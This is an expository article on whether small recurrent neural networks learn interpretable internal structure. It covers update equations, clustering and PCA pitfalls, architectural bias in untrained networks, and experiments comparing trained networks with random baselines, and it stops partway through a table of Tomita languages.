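# Whether small trained recurrent networks learn interpretable internal structure, and how to test for it

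## Small recurrent networks and what counts as structure in them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a stream of measurements, one item at a time. After each item it computes a new list of numbers, called the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the new item. In the simplest design nothing else passes from one step to the next, so early items can affect later outputs only through the hidden state. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that define its update rule, until the outputs match a set of examples. Because training scores only the outputs, the hidden state can be arranged in any way that produces the right ones.

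Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to find out whether training gives recurrent networks an internal structure that a person can understand. Some compare the network with a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them on each input symbol. Others treat it as a dynamical system and study its trajectory, the sequence of hidden states it visits during an input. Van Rossem and Saxe note in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) that both approaches have a long literature, and they use automata because they are interested in algorithms.

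Small networks make the question tractable because a person can print out every weight and choose a task with a known solution. The question is still hard, because a tidy picture of hidden states may come from the architecture, the data or the method of analysis rather than from anything the network learned. Distinguishing these cases requires exact definitions of the network, the tools and the word "structure".

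### The update equations

The simplest recurrent network bears the name of Jeffrey Elman, who proposed it in 1990. Goldberg (2015), in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives its update rule, which in column-vector notation reads:

```
h(t) = φ( W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b )
```

Here x(t) is the input at step t, a vector of m numbers, and h(t) is the hidden state, a vector of d numbers. W is a d × m matrix of weights on the input, U is a d × d matrix of weights on the previous hidden state, and b is a vector of d biases, which are constants added at each step. The function φ acts on each number separately. It is usually tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network starts from a fixed h(0), often all zeros, and applies the same W, U and b at every step. A separate readout,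 commonly a weighted sum, turns h(t) into an output. Each of the d entries of h(t) is a unit, or neuron, and *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) and most other work use d as the size of the network.

Elman networks are hard to train on long sequences. The training signal runs backwards from an error through all the earlier steps, and Goldberg explains that it shrinks so quickly on the way that it does not reach the early inputs. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, counters this with a second vector, the cell state c(t), and with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry, an operation with the symbol ⊙. The function σ, the sigmoid, keeps the gate values in that range. With one bias vector per gate, as in *Larger-Context Language Modelling* (2015), the equations are:

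```
i(t) = σ( Wi x(t) + Ui h(t−1) + bi )       input gate
f(t) = σ( Wf x(t) + Uf h(t−1) + bf )       forget gate
o(t) = σ( Wo x(t) + Uo h(t−1) + bo )       output gate
g(t) = tanh( Wg x(t) + Ug h(t−1) + bg )    candidate
c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t)         cell state
h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh( c(t) )                 hidden state
```

Each of the first four lines has its own W, U and b, with the same roles and shapes as in the Elman network. The candidate g(t) holds proposed new content. The input gate sets how much of it enters the cell state, the forget gate sets how much of the old cell state survives, and the output gate sets how much of the result appears in the hidden state. When the forget value for an entry of the cell state stays near 1 and the input value near 0, that entry can last almost unchanged for many steps. Because the update is a sum, an entry of c(t) can also grow well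 past 1, while every entry of h(t) stays between −1 and 1. Goldberg therefore counts both c(t) and h(t) as the state of an LSTM, 2d numbers in all. An analyst who records only h(t) misses part of what the network carries forward.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, does without the separate cell state. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it as a simpler relative of the LSTM. Their equations, with the biases that later versions often add, are:

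```
r(t) = σ( Wr x(t) + Ur h(t−1) + br )                  reset gate
z(t) = σ( Wz x(t) + Uz h(t−1) + bz )                  update gate
n(t) = tanh( Wn x(t) + Un ( r(t) ⊙ h(t−1) ) + bn )    candidate
h(t) = z(t) ⊙ h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) ⊙ n(t)              hidden state
```

The update gate blends old and new, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares it to a mixing valve for hot and cold water. A reset value near 0 removes an old entry from the computation of the candidate. Cho and colleagues expected units to specialise by time scale during training, with frequently active reset gates in units for short-range dependencies and mostly active update gates in units for long-range ones. Checking this claim about internal structure requires care because gate conventions differ. In the equations above, a z value near 1 preserves the old state, but Goldberg's version swaps the two weights,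 so the same value overwrites it. The PyTorch library's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.rnn* keeps the original meaning of z but applies the reset gate after the multiplication by Un instead of before it.

### How small is small

An LSTM with 4 units and 2 inputs has 112 parameters. Each of its four blocks (three gates and the candidate) has 4 × 2 = 8 input weights, 4 × 4 = 16 recurrent weights and 4 biases, for a total of 28. In general, an LSTM with d units and m inputs has 4d(m + d + 1) parameters. With 4 units and 2 inputs, a GRU has three blocks and 84 parameters, and an Elman network has one block and 28. A readout with a single output would add 4 weights and a bias.

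In PyTorch, this LSTM has 128 parameters because the library stores two bias vectors per block. According to a comment in its code, the standard definition requires only one, and the second is there for compatibility with cuDNN, Nvidia's library for running neural networks on graphics processors. PyTorch's *LSTM* documentation shows the two biases added together, so the 16 extra parameters don't expand the set of functions that the network can compute.

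"Small" here means having between two and a few hundred hidden units. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models near the lower end of this range. It contains recurrent networks and transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and a two-unit recurrent network in the collection has 10. In larger networks, the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the number of units, and an LSTM with 2 inputs and 100 units has 41,200 parameters. The translation network of Cho and colleagues has 1,000 hidden units in each of its two halves, which puts it outside the range.

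### PCA and k-means as procedures

The hidden state of a two-unit network can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, but the hidden state of a 100-unit network is a point in 100 dimensions, which nobody can view directly. Analysts therefore run the network on many sequences, record the hidden state after every item, and summarise the resulting cloud of points.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which the hidden states vary most. The analyst subtracts the average hidden state from every recorded one and computes the d × d covariance matrix, which holds each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The analyst then plots each hidden state's coordinates along the two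 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The sum of those two eigenvalues, divided by the sum of all of them, is the share of variance that the plot retains. PCA does not use the network's outputs, so a direction can rank highly even if the readout does not depend on it.

k-means sorts the points into groups. The analyst chooses a number k and places k centres, often at random. The algorithm then assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until no assignment changes. Each round lowers the total squared distance between points and their centres or leaves it the same, but different starting centres can lead to different final groups. The algorithm returns a partition into groups for whatever k the analyst picked, even for a featureless cloud.

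*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the usual way to extract an automaton from a network, which is to cluster the hidden states, draw an arrow from cluster to cluster for each input symbol, and reduce the diagram to its smallest equivalent form. An older method divided each unit's range into bins and treated every combination of bins as a state. With two bins per unit, 2 units give 4 combinations and 100 units give about 10³⁰, which is one reason to prefer k-means. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the assumption behind all such methods the clustering hypothesis. It also explains that when the hypothesis fits badly, one symbol can lead from the same cluster to two different ones. A common remedy is to keep only the more frequent arrow. This makes the diagram look deterministic,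 but it removes the conflicting cases that might have shown that the cluster was not a real state.

### Information-processing states

In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs, regardless of the distance between them. This definition of an information-processing state is central to Kolen's argument in *Fool's Gold*, an early critique of automaton extraction. For an Elman network or a GRU, an information-processing state is thus a class of hidden states that produce the same outputs whatever inputs follow. For an LSTM, the class consists of pairs of hidden state and cell state, since the next step depends on both.

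Kolen objected that clustering ignores this definition, and he built a network to show this. It has three tanh units and no input, and it outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The points first fell on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region in which the network moves. Any reasonable clustering would have grouped the starting states together, yet they later produced different outputs. Making the clusters smaller only delays the split. A network this sensitive to its starting point is deterministic, but an automaton extracted from its clusters will appear to move at random.

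Nearness can mislead in the opposite direction too, and two units are enough to show it. The following network is a constructed example, with weights written by hand. Its task is to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd, which van Rossem and Saxe call the streaming parity task. The update rule, with the old values on the right, is:

```
h1 = ReLU( h1 − 2 h2 + x )
h2 = ReLU( h1 − 2 h2 + x − 1 )
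```

This is an Elman network with both input weights equal to 1, both rows of U equal to (1, −2), and biases 0 and −1. The readout is h1 − 2h2, and the network starts at (0,0). On the input 1, 1, 0, 1 it runs as follows.

| Input | Hidden state (h1, h2) | Output h1 − 2h2 | Number of 1s so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0,0) | 0 | even |
| 1 | (1,0) | 1 | odd |
| 1 | (2,1) | 0 | even |
| 0 | (0,0) | 0 | even |
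| 1 | (1,0) | 1 | odd |

A plot of the hidden states shows three points, the only ones that any sequence of 0s and 1s can produce. These points correspond to only two information-processing states, because (0,0) and (2,1) both mean "even". From either of them, an input of 0 leads to (0,0) and an input of 1 leads to (1,0). Their outputs also agree, so no future input can distinguish them.

The two even points, (0,0) and (2,1), are nonetheless the farthest apart, at a distance of about 2.24, while the odd point (1,0) is only 1 away from (0,0). For a long random input string with equally many 0s and 1s, the best k-means grouping with k = 2 puts the odd point with (0,0) and leaves (2,1) alone. With k = 3, k-means finds all three points, and the final reduction step of automaton extraction correctly merges the two even ones. If the analyst uses PCA and keeps only the first direction, which holds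 about 93% of the variance, the odd point lies between the two even ones, so no single threshold separates odd from even.

A trained network's hidden states can also form more clusters than the minimal automaton has states. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes a network whose hidden states formed 8 clusters, which a standard minimisation algorithm reduced to an automaton with 5 states. Counting visible clusters therefore gives, at best, the number of states before equivalent ones are merged.

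The definition is hard to apply in practice because "all possible future inputs" is an infinite set. One continuation with different outputs proves that two hidden states differ, but no finite number of agreeing continuations proves that they are the same unless the analyst knows something more, as in the parity network, where both even points lead to identical successors. Exact minimisation is routine for a finite automaton, but a trained network has real-valued hidden states and may never visit the same one twice, so the analyst has to decide how close two vectors must be to count as one. Kolen concluded from this that the notion of an information-processing state makes no sense for systems with a continuous state space. Van Rossem and Saxe use automata for tasks that an automaton can describe, and allow that an automaton may give an incomplete account where the data are more complex or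 continuous. Their position seems more useful for small networks on symbolic tasks, where the task fixes the possible inputs and the correct outputs, and an analyst can at least test whether two hidden states agree on every continuation up to some length.

### Four claims about structure

People who report structure in a recurrent network may be making any of four claims, and evidence for a weaker claim is often taken as evidence for a stronger one.

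The weakest claim of structure is that an analyst can see a pattern in the hidden states or decode a variable from them. A plot may be enough to suggest a pattern. Decoding usually involves a probe, a separate model trained to predict a chosen variable from the hidden state, and the probe must remain accurate on sequences it was not trained on. The evidence should also include a comparison with a null model, a simpler process that lacks the claimed structure, because PCA and clustering can produce orderly shapes from unstructured data. Even a pattern that passes this test may depend on how the analyst chose to describe the system. Kolen illustrates this with a dot on a wheel that turns at constant speed, observed at regular intervals. If the observer records only "left" or "right", the records from many such wheels form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognize. If the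 observer instead divides the circle into three regions, the same wheels produce a context-sensitive language, which is in a more complex class. A successful probe may also compute the variable itself. For example, if a hidden state merely stores the last five bits, a flexible probe can compute their parity even though the network never did.

Showing that training produced the pattern also requires running the same analysis on an untrained control, which is the same architecture with its initial random weights. The control is needed because recurrent networks tend to group their hidden states by recent input even before training. Goldberg remarks that later items are likely to affect the state more strongly than earlier ones unless the update rule specifically prevents it. Training's effect is the difference between the trained network and its control, preferably measured over several training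 runs from different random starts, since a single run may be a fluke. Training contributed nothing to the parity network's perfect pattern, so the strength of a pattern is little evidence of where it came from.

The claim that the network uses the pattern is causal, and the evidence for it comes from changing the hidden state and observing the output. One method is ablation, which removes a unit or a direction. If the analyst holds h2 at zero in the parity network, the rule for h1 becomes plain addition, so the network counts the 1s instead of tracking their parity. Its outputs on 1, 1, 0, 1 change from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 1, 2, 2, 3. The wrong outputs show that h2 matters, but many different hypotheses about its role predict errors of some kind.

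An interchange intervention is more specific. The analyst replaces part or all of one run's hidden state with that of another run and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Suppose one run of the parity network has read 1, 1 and its hidden state is (2,1). Replacing that state with (1,0) should flip every later output. Replacing it with (0,0) should leave every later output unchanged, even though (0,0) is more than twice as far from (2,1) as it is from (1,0). Both predictions are correct. A hypothesis that each position in the plot has a different meaning would have failed the second test.

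The strongest claim is that the pattern accounts for the network's behaviour. A successful intervention is not enough to show this, because a network may use a variable and still depend on much else. The claim requires an account that gives the outputs without running the network. The parity network has a short one. Let u be the old value of h1 − 2h2, which is 0 or 1, and let s = u + x. The new h1 equals s, and the new h2 is 1 when s is 2 and 0 otherwise. The new output, s − 2h2, is then 0, 1 or 0 for s equal to 0, 1 or 2, which is the parity rule. Because the new output is again 0 or 1, the argument holds for sequences of any length.

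Trained networks seldom implement an algorithm exactly, so an account of one has to predict its errors as well as its correct outputs. It has to do so on inputs that the analyst did not use in forming it, including longer ones. An automaton that gives the correct answer on every string describes the task well, but if the network is wrong on one string in twenty, the automaton does not explain those errors. A more demanding test is a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights without sampling its behaviour. Predicting how often a network will fail, and on which inputs, explains more of it than naming the algorithm it resembles.

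## What recurrent networks show before any training

Untrained Elman networks already group their hidden states by recent input. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, recounts that in 1988 Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland published a cluster diagram of an untrained network's hidden states, which were grouped by the most recent symbol. Christiansen and Chater later named this effect the architectural bias of recurrent networks.

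Kolen demonstrated the effect with a sigmoid network of only two hidden units, whose weights he drew from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As in any Elman network, the four recurrent weights were the same for every symbol, and each symbol added its own constants to the units' inputs. Without training the network, he ran it on every string of up to eight symbols from the Reber grammar, a small finite automaton, and clustered the resulting hidden states. Strings with the same last two symbols ended up together.

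In the Reber grammar, the last two symbols also determine the automaton's state, so Kolen's clusters matched the states of an automaton the network had never learned. The 1988 group had later credited such clusters to training on next-symbol prediction. Kolen disagreed, pointing out that one can always write a readout that assigns the correct state label to each cluster of a random network. But he noted that the Reber strings covered much the same region as random strings, so a readout that divides the space with flat boundaries would struggle to tell valid strings from invalid ones.

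### The contraction bound

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat each input symbol s as a map from the old hidden state to the new one. They assume that every such map is a contraction, meaning it multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most some constant C below 1.

Take two histories with different beginnings and the same last r symbols. Let x and y be the hidden states at the point where the shared ending starts. Each shared symbol applies the same map to both states, so:

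```
after 1 shared symbol:     distance ≤ C  · |x − y|
after 2 shared symbols:    distance ≤ C² · |x − y|
after r shared symbols:    distance ≤ C^r · |x − y|  ≤  C^r · √N
```

The last step uses the maximum distance between hidden states. The N units are sigmoids with values between 0 and 1, so every hidden state lies in an N-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, where no two points are more than √N apart.

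With C = 0.5, N = 16 and r = 10, the bound is (1/1024) × 4, or about 0.004, so two histories that agree on their last ten symbols lead to almost the same point, however much they differed earlier. The bound is 0.125 with five shared symbols and 2 with one.

The hidden states therefore cluster by recent input. All histories that end in a given symbol land in one region of the cube, those that also share the second-last symbol land in a smaller region inside it, and so on. But the bound gives no minimum distance between histories with different endings. The input weights separate them by pushing the hidden state in a different direction for each symbol. Kolen found that clear clusters appear once the regions for different symbols stop overlapping. In *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo and Hammer (2003) proved that the hidden states form fractal clusters. They bounded the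 fractal dimension by the entropy of the input source, scaled by a factor that depends on the network's weights.

### When the condition holds

Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén give a test for contraction in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*. A network contracts if the largest singular value of its recurrent matrix U, multiplied by the steepest slope of its activation function, is below 1. The largest singular value is the most that U can stretch any vector. The logistic sigmoid has a maximum slope of 1/4, so a sigmoid network contracts whenever the largest singular value of U is below 4.

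The networks in the 2004 experiments started with weights drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. For 16 units, the largest singular value is about 2.3 by a standard estimate from random matrix theory, so C ≈ 0.58, close to the value in the worked example. Kolen's weights were larger, but his networks had only two units, and more than 99% of random draws at that size still meet the same test.

With tanh the margin is much thinner, because its maximum slope is 1. *Benchmarking Learning Efficiency in Deep Reservoir Computing* (2022) initializes its fully trained networks with a common rule, drawing weights uniformly from between −1/√d and 1/√d for d hidden units. The same estimate gives U a largest singular value of about 1.15, so a single step can stretch some differences between states. The eigenvalues of U, which govern the effect of applying it repeatedly, have magnitudes of at most about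 0.58 in a large network, so differences near the zero state should still shrink over several steps. Recency clusters are therefore likely in such a network, but an analyst would have to measure them because the one-step proof does not guarantee them.

Contraction also limits what the network can compute. Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, supplied the formal theory. A definite memory machine is a device whose output depends only on the last L symbols. If a network contracts and its readout multiplies distances by at most a constant κ, then some definite memory machine reproduces its outputs to within any chosen error ε. The required memory is:

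```
L = log( ε / (κ · D) ) / log C
```

Here D is the diameter of the space of hidden states. For C = 0.5, κ = 1, D = 4 and ε = 0.01, L comes to 8.6, so a machine that sees nine symbols is enough. Conversely, a recurrent network with small weights can simulate any definite memory machine.

A contracting network therefore cannot solve some tasks, such as parity, where a single 1 at the start of a string changes the correct answer at the end, however long the string is. A network that tracks parity on strings of every length must no longer be contracting, so recency clustering cannot explain its success. Recency clustering could still explain success on tasks that depend on a few recent symbols, like the Reber grammar.

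The bias may also help learning. Hammer and Tiňo proved that recurrent networks with a fixed contraction factor are "probably approximately correct" learnable, which means that enough examples give a low error with high probability, whatever the distribution of inputs. General recurrent networks with unlimited precision lack that guarantee.

### Predicting from an untrained network

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková measured how much useful information the hidden states hold, which clusters in a plot don't show. Their five-step procedure built predictors, which they called neural prediction machines, out of networks before and after training.

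1. Run the network over a training sequence with its weights fixed, and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group the recorded states into M clusters with k-means. The experiments used up to 300 clusters.
3. Run the network over the same sequence again. For each cluster i and symbol a, count N(i,a), the number of times that a comes next when the hidden state is in cluster i.
4. Convert the counts into probabilities with the formula below, where A is the number of symbols and γ = 1/A keeps unseen symbols from getting a probability of zero.
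5. On new data, keep running the network itself. At each step, find the cluster centre nearest to the hidden state and use that cluster's probabilities.

```
P(a | i) = ( γ + N(i,a) ) / ( γA + total count in cluster i )
```

Suppose there are four symbols and the network visits a cluster seven times. Symbol 1 comes next six times and symbol 2 once. The formula gives symbol 1 a probability of 6.25/8, or 0.78, and symbol 2 a probability of 1.25/8, or 0.16. The other two symbols get 0.03 each.

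This predictor keeps the random recurrent weights and replaces only the readout, so "untrained" refers to the recurrent part. The predictor learns its cluster centres and counts from data, but only for hidden states that the random weights have already arranged.

The comparison also included variable memory length Markov models. An ordinary Markov model of order L predicts from the last L symbols, so with four symbols and L = 5 it has 1,024 contexts to estimate. The variable-length version uses a longer context only where an extra symbol clearly changes the prediction. It is a natural comparison for an untrained network because the neural prediction machine also has longer memory in some contexts than in others. This happens because k-means places more centres where hidden states are dense, which is where many histories share a long ending.

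### What training added on two data sets

The score in these experiments is a normalised log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each symbol in a test sequence, averaged over the sequence. The logarithm's base, A, is the number of symbols in the alphabet. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that gives four symbols equal probabilities scores 1 when those four are the whole alphabet.

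One data set came from a laser in a chaotic regime. The researchers sorted 10,000 changes in its intensity into four symbols, using 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The other was an artificial language with three rules, in which R becomes 1R3, 2R4 or nothing. Each string has a first half of 1s and 2s and a second half that mirrors it in 3s and 4s, as in 122443. A predictor with finite memory can't get the second half right in general, because the last symbol depends on the first, however long the string is.

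The language also has a calculable floor. In a string of 2k symbols, the first symbol has two possible values. Each of the next k symbols has three, because the predictor doesn't know where the first half ends. The remaining k − 1 symbols are certain. If the possible values are treated as equally likely, the average is 0.477 for the test data, which has about 6.2 symbols per string.

These are the results for networks with 16 hidden units, with the network figures averaged over ten runs:

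| Predictor | Laser | Recursive language |
|---|---|---|
| Best variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Prediction machine from untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network, own output | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Prediction machine from trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Calculated floor | – | 0.477 |

Training added little on the laser data. An untrained network with a counting readout already beat the best Markov model and achieved about 97% of the trained network's improvement over guessing. Someone who saw only the trained network's result of 0.14 could easily have concluded that it had learned the laser's dynamics.

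Training mattered much more on the recursive language, where it lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.52, about 79% of the way to the floor. The trained network also beat the best Markov model by 0.10, so it can't have been relying only on recent symbols the way those models do. Even here, the untrained network achieved about two thirds of the trained network's improvement over guessing.

Both prediction machines have the same kind of readout, so comparing them isolates the change in the hidden states. Kolen had suggested that training mostly adjusts how the readout reads the hidden state. The laser result is compatible with that, since the change in the hidden states improved the score by only 0.03. The result on the recursive language is evidence against it as a general account, because the same readout procedure scored 0.68 on the hidden states from before training and 0.51 on those from after.

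The comparison slightly favours the trained networks because Tiňo and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the best overall performance. Even so, they could not consistently train networks with 4 or 8 units to match the Markov models. They recommend comparing every trained network with both a variable-length Markov model and a prediction machine taken from the same network before training. In a later review, Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén add that fixed-order Markov models, which some language studies had used, are often too weak a baseline.

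More recent theory also treats training as having to overcome the randomness of the starting weights. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (Bauer, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares recurrent networks with deep networks that have separate weights in each layer. On tasks typical of deep networks, the two kinds of network behave identically until the learning signal passes a threshold strength relative to that randomness. Above the threshold, only the recurrent networks develop representations that are correlated across time steps. Mean-field theories like this one are usually exact only for very wide networks, so the threshold may be much less sharp at 16 units.

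### Can clusters be states?

A good prediction score doesn't establish that the clusters are states. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* raises two objections to calling them states. One is based on his hand-built tanh network, in which a thousand points from a ball of radius 0.01 spread within 50 steps over the whole attractor, the region where the network's trajectories stay. The largest distance between any two of the points grows exponentially until they span the attractor, so using smaller clusters only delays the separation of points that start in the same cluster.

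This can't happen in a contracting network, where two hidden states that receive the same inputs only get closer. The objection therefore doesn't apply to an untrained network with small weights, but it does apply to networks that training has made non-contracting, including any that have learned parity or another task that requires unlimited memory.

Kolen's other objection is that a system's apparent complexity depends on the observer. The grammar of the turning wheel, for example, changes when the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two. With two regions, each turn produces a run of r's (for right) and then a run of l's (for left), and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. Across wheels of every speed, the runs can have any length. A finite automaton can't check that they match, because it would have to count arbitrarily high, but a context-free grammar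 can pair the r's with the l's. A third region adds a third run, and no context-free grammar can match three unbounded counts. The wheel does the same thing in both cases, and Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias determines whether a system looks like a finite automaton.

Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková reply that both objections apply to methods that extract an automaton and then discard the network. A neural prediction machine keeps the network and uses its original weights to update the hidden state at each step. It therefore needs no rules for which cluster follows which, and a cluster that splits causes no contradiction. The clusters serve only to group hidden states that give similar probabilities for the next symbol.

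The reply works for prediction, but it depends on a weaker notion of state. An information-processing state requires agreement on all possible futures, whereas a cluster in a prediction machine requires agreement only on the next symbol. One acknowledged drawback is that the method gives up the compact description an automaton would provide. A test score partly answers the observer problem, because it can rule out a bad way of dividing the space, but it doesn't identify a single good one. On the recursive language, the trained networks' machines averaged 0.51 with anywhere from 20 to 140 clusters, so the score gives no reason to think that the network has any particular number of states in that range.

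### Gates and slower forgetting

The proofs above concern Elman-type networks, and carrying them over to an LSTM takes some care. Suppose that two LSTMs have identical weights and different histories, and that from some point on they receive the same inputs. If their gates and candidates also took the same values, the difference between their cell states c and c′ would follow a simple rule:

```
c(t) − c′(t) = f(t) ⊙ ( c(t−1) − c′(t−1) )
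```

The forget gate then plays the part of the contraction factor C. A constant forget value has the following effect:

| Forget value | Difference left after 10 steps | Steps until under 1% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.73 | 4% | 15 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 459 |

An LSTM with small random weights and zero biases has forget-gate values near 0.5, so it should group its cell states by recent input much as an Elman network does. Practitioners often start the forget bias at 1 instead, which gives values of about 0.73. At a forget value of 0.99, the cell state still contracts, but so slowly that the first word of a sentence affects it long after the sentence ends. The bound still holds in that case, but it does not predict any useful grouping by recent words.

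In a real LSTM, the gates depend on the previous hidden state, so they differ between the two runs, which adds terms to the rule. In one such term, the difference between the two forget gates multiplies the cell state itself. If forget values never exceed F, a cell state that starts at zero can grow to at most 1/(1 − F), which is 2 for F = 0.5 and 100 for F = 0.99. As F approaches 1, the recurrent weights must therefore shrink to keep these terms small. The contraction argument still applies to an LSTM with small enough recurrent weights and forget values safely below 1, but it fails as the forget values approach 1.

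An LSTM can learn to avoid this decay. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs* (2018) shows that LSTMs can easily implement counting and that trained LSTMs do use it. With a forget gate value of 1, a cell can add to its stored value at each relevant symbol and lose nothing in between. Under finite precision, GRUs and Elman networks with squashing activations such as tanh are strictly weaker because they lack this ability to count. The decay argument has the same form for a GRU, with the update gate in place of the forget gate. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes LSTMs and GRUs as nonlinear exponential moving averages, which mix old and new values in proportions that the gates set.

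A large forget-gate bias gives a gated network long memory before any training. Long memory is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the analyst knows how the gates were initialized. An untrained control needs the same architecture and the same rule for drawing the initial weights and biases.

Two papers on networks with fixed recurrent weights show that performance depends on the initial weights, the architecture and the task. *Empirical Boundaries of Reservoir Computing for Few-Shot Sequence Pattern Tasks* (2026) tests two ways of setting the recurrent weights, independent random entries and a scheme labelled ON, on twelve tasks with five random seeds. The network needed ON to solve a task that requires copying its input, but independent entries had the lower error on at least one other task, 0.023 against 0.048. *Explicit Interaction Architectures for Dynamical Learning* (2026) varies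 the architecture and holds the size at 12 state variables. A structured recurrent unit beat a conventional random network at identifying one nonlinear system, but the random network did better on NARMA10, a standard benchmark for predicting a series from its recent past. An untrained network can therefore be a strong or weak baseline depending on the task, and comparing a trained network with an untrained one that has a different design or initialisation may lead to the wrong conclusion about what training contributed.

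### A trained LSTM beside a random reservoir

The fixed networks in those experiments are an example of reservoir computing. In an echo state network, the best-known form, a large recurrent layer called the reservoir has fixed random weights, and training fits only the readout. Because any structure in the reservoir's units is there without training, a reservoir is a useful baseline for a trained network on the same task.

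Variengien and Hinaut (2020), in *A Journey in ESN and LSTM Visualisations on a Language Task*, made this comparison with a 20-unit LSTM and a reservoir of 1,000 units. The networks received sentences one word at a time. Each sentence described one object, as in "there is a blue cup on the left", or two objects joined by "and". The networks had to output the type, colour and position of each object. Variengien and Hinaut used 1,000 sentences for training and 1,000 for testing. The training targets described the whole scene, including details the sentence left out, so the networks had to learn which words went with which features.

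Both networks learned the task. Over 30 runs, the LSTM left out or misreported something the sentence specified in an average of 0.037% of cases, compared with 0.21% for the reservoir. On a stricter measure that also counts added details as errors, the figures were 1.5% and 5.7%. The reservoir preserves information across a sentence because its units change slowly. At each step they keep 95% of their old value and take 5% from a new one, much like an LSTM with forget values of 0.95.

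Variengien and Hinaut then looked at single units. One LSTM cell changed most at "and", the word that separates the two object descriptions. Its average change was 0.70 there and 0.30 at "glass", the next most influential word. Reservoir unit 838 also changed most at "and", by an average of 0.030, compared with 0.0031 at "left", its next most influential word. This random unit's response was much smaller than the trained cell's but more selective, with a change at "and" almost ten times that at "left". The trained cell's change at "and" was about 2.3 times that at "glass".

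The selection procedure explains much of this. For each of the 22 outputs, the researchers listed the 20 reservoir units with the largest readout weights. Unit 838 was one of five units that appeared on more than five of these lists. The reservoir has 1,000 units, and the vocabulary has 20 words, counting the sentence start and end markers. If a unit's jump at a word depends mainly on a random input weight, about one unit in 20, or about 50 in total, will respond most to "and". The readout can give a large weight to whichever of these is useful.

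Variengien and Hinaut describe the LSTM as creating features and the reservoir as selecting them, and they find it striking that the two converge on a similar strategy. Their description of the reservoir is accurate, but it weakens the case that the LSTM cell's response is a sign of learned structure, because a unit can react to a clause boundary without any training. A chance match is less likely in the LSTM, which had only 20 units to search, but an untrained LSTM of the same size would be a better comparison than a reservoir 50 times larger. The measurements also cover only the change at the word itself, so they can't distinguish an LSTM cell that holds its new value until the end of the sentence from a reservoir unit that jumps and drifts back.

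Whole hidden states give better evidence that training changed something. Variengien and Hinaut mapped them in two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. In the LSTM's map, two sentences that described the same first object in different words reached the same spot at "and", although the words just before it were "is green" in one and "on the middle" in the other. Recency alone does not explain this. The map also reversed the order found in a contracting network, where the newest symbols set the coarse divisions and older symbols the fine ones. Here, the type of the first object separated whole islands of points, and features of the second object made only fine divisions within them.

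Variengien and Hinaut call this nesting fractal and attribute it to learning. But fractal clusters alone are weak evidence of learning, because Tiňo and Hammer proved that networks with small initial weights have them before any training. Random weights are less likely to produce the reversed order and the merging of different wordings. Mapping the LSTM the same way before training would show whether it already had these two features.

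## Networks trained on languages with a known finite automaton

Unlike the sentences that Variengien and Hinaut used, a regular language comes with a list of the internal states that a correct network should have. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognize, and exactly one of the automata that recognize it has the fewest states, apart from how the states are named. The states of this minimal automaton are the information-processing states of the task. An experimenter can run the automaton and a trained network on the same string, label each hidden state with the automaton's state at that step, and then compare any structure in the network with a known answer.

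Most experiments of this kind use some or all of seven languages that Tomita published in 1982. The definitions below follow *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022). Tomita found the state counts by exhaustive search, and *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) reproduces them.

| Language | Strings it contains | States in the minimal automaton |
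|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | only a's | 2 |
| Tomita 2 | ab repeated any number of times | 3 |
| Tomita 3 | no odd run of a's followed directly by an odd run of b's | 5 |
| Tomita 4 | no three a's in a row | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | an even number of a's and an even number of b's | 4 |
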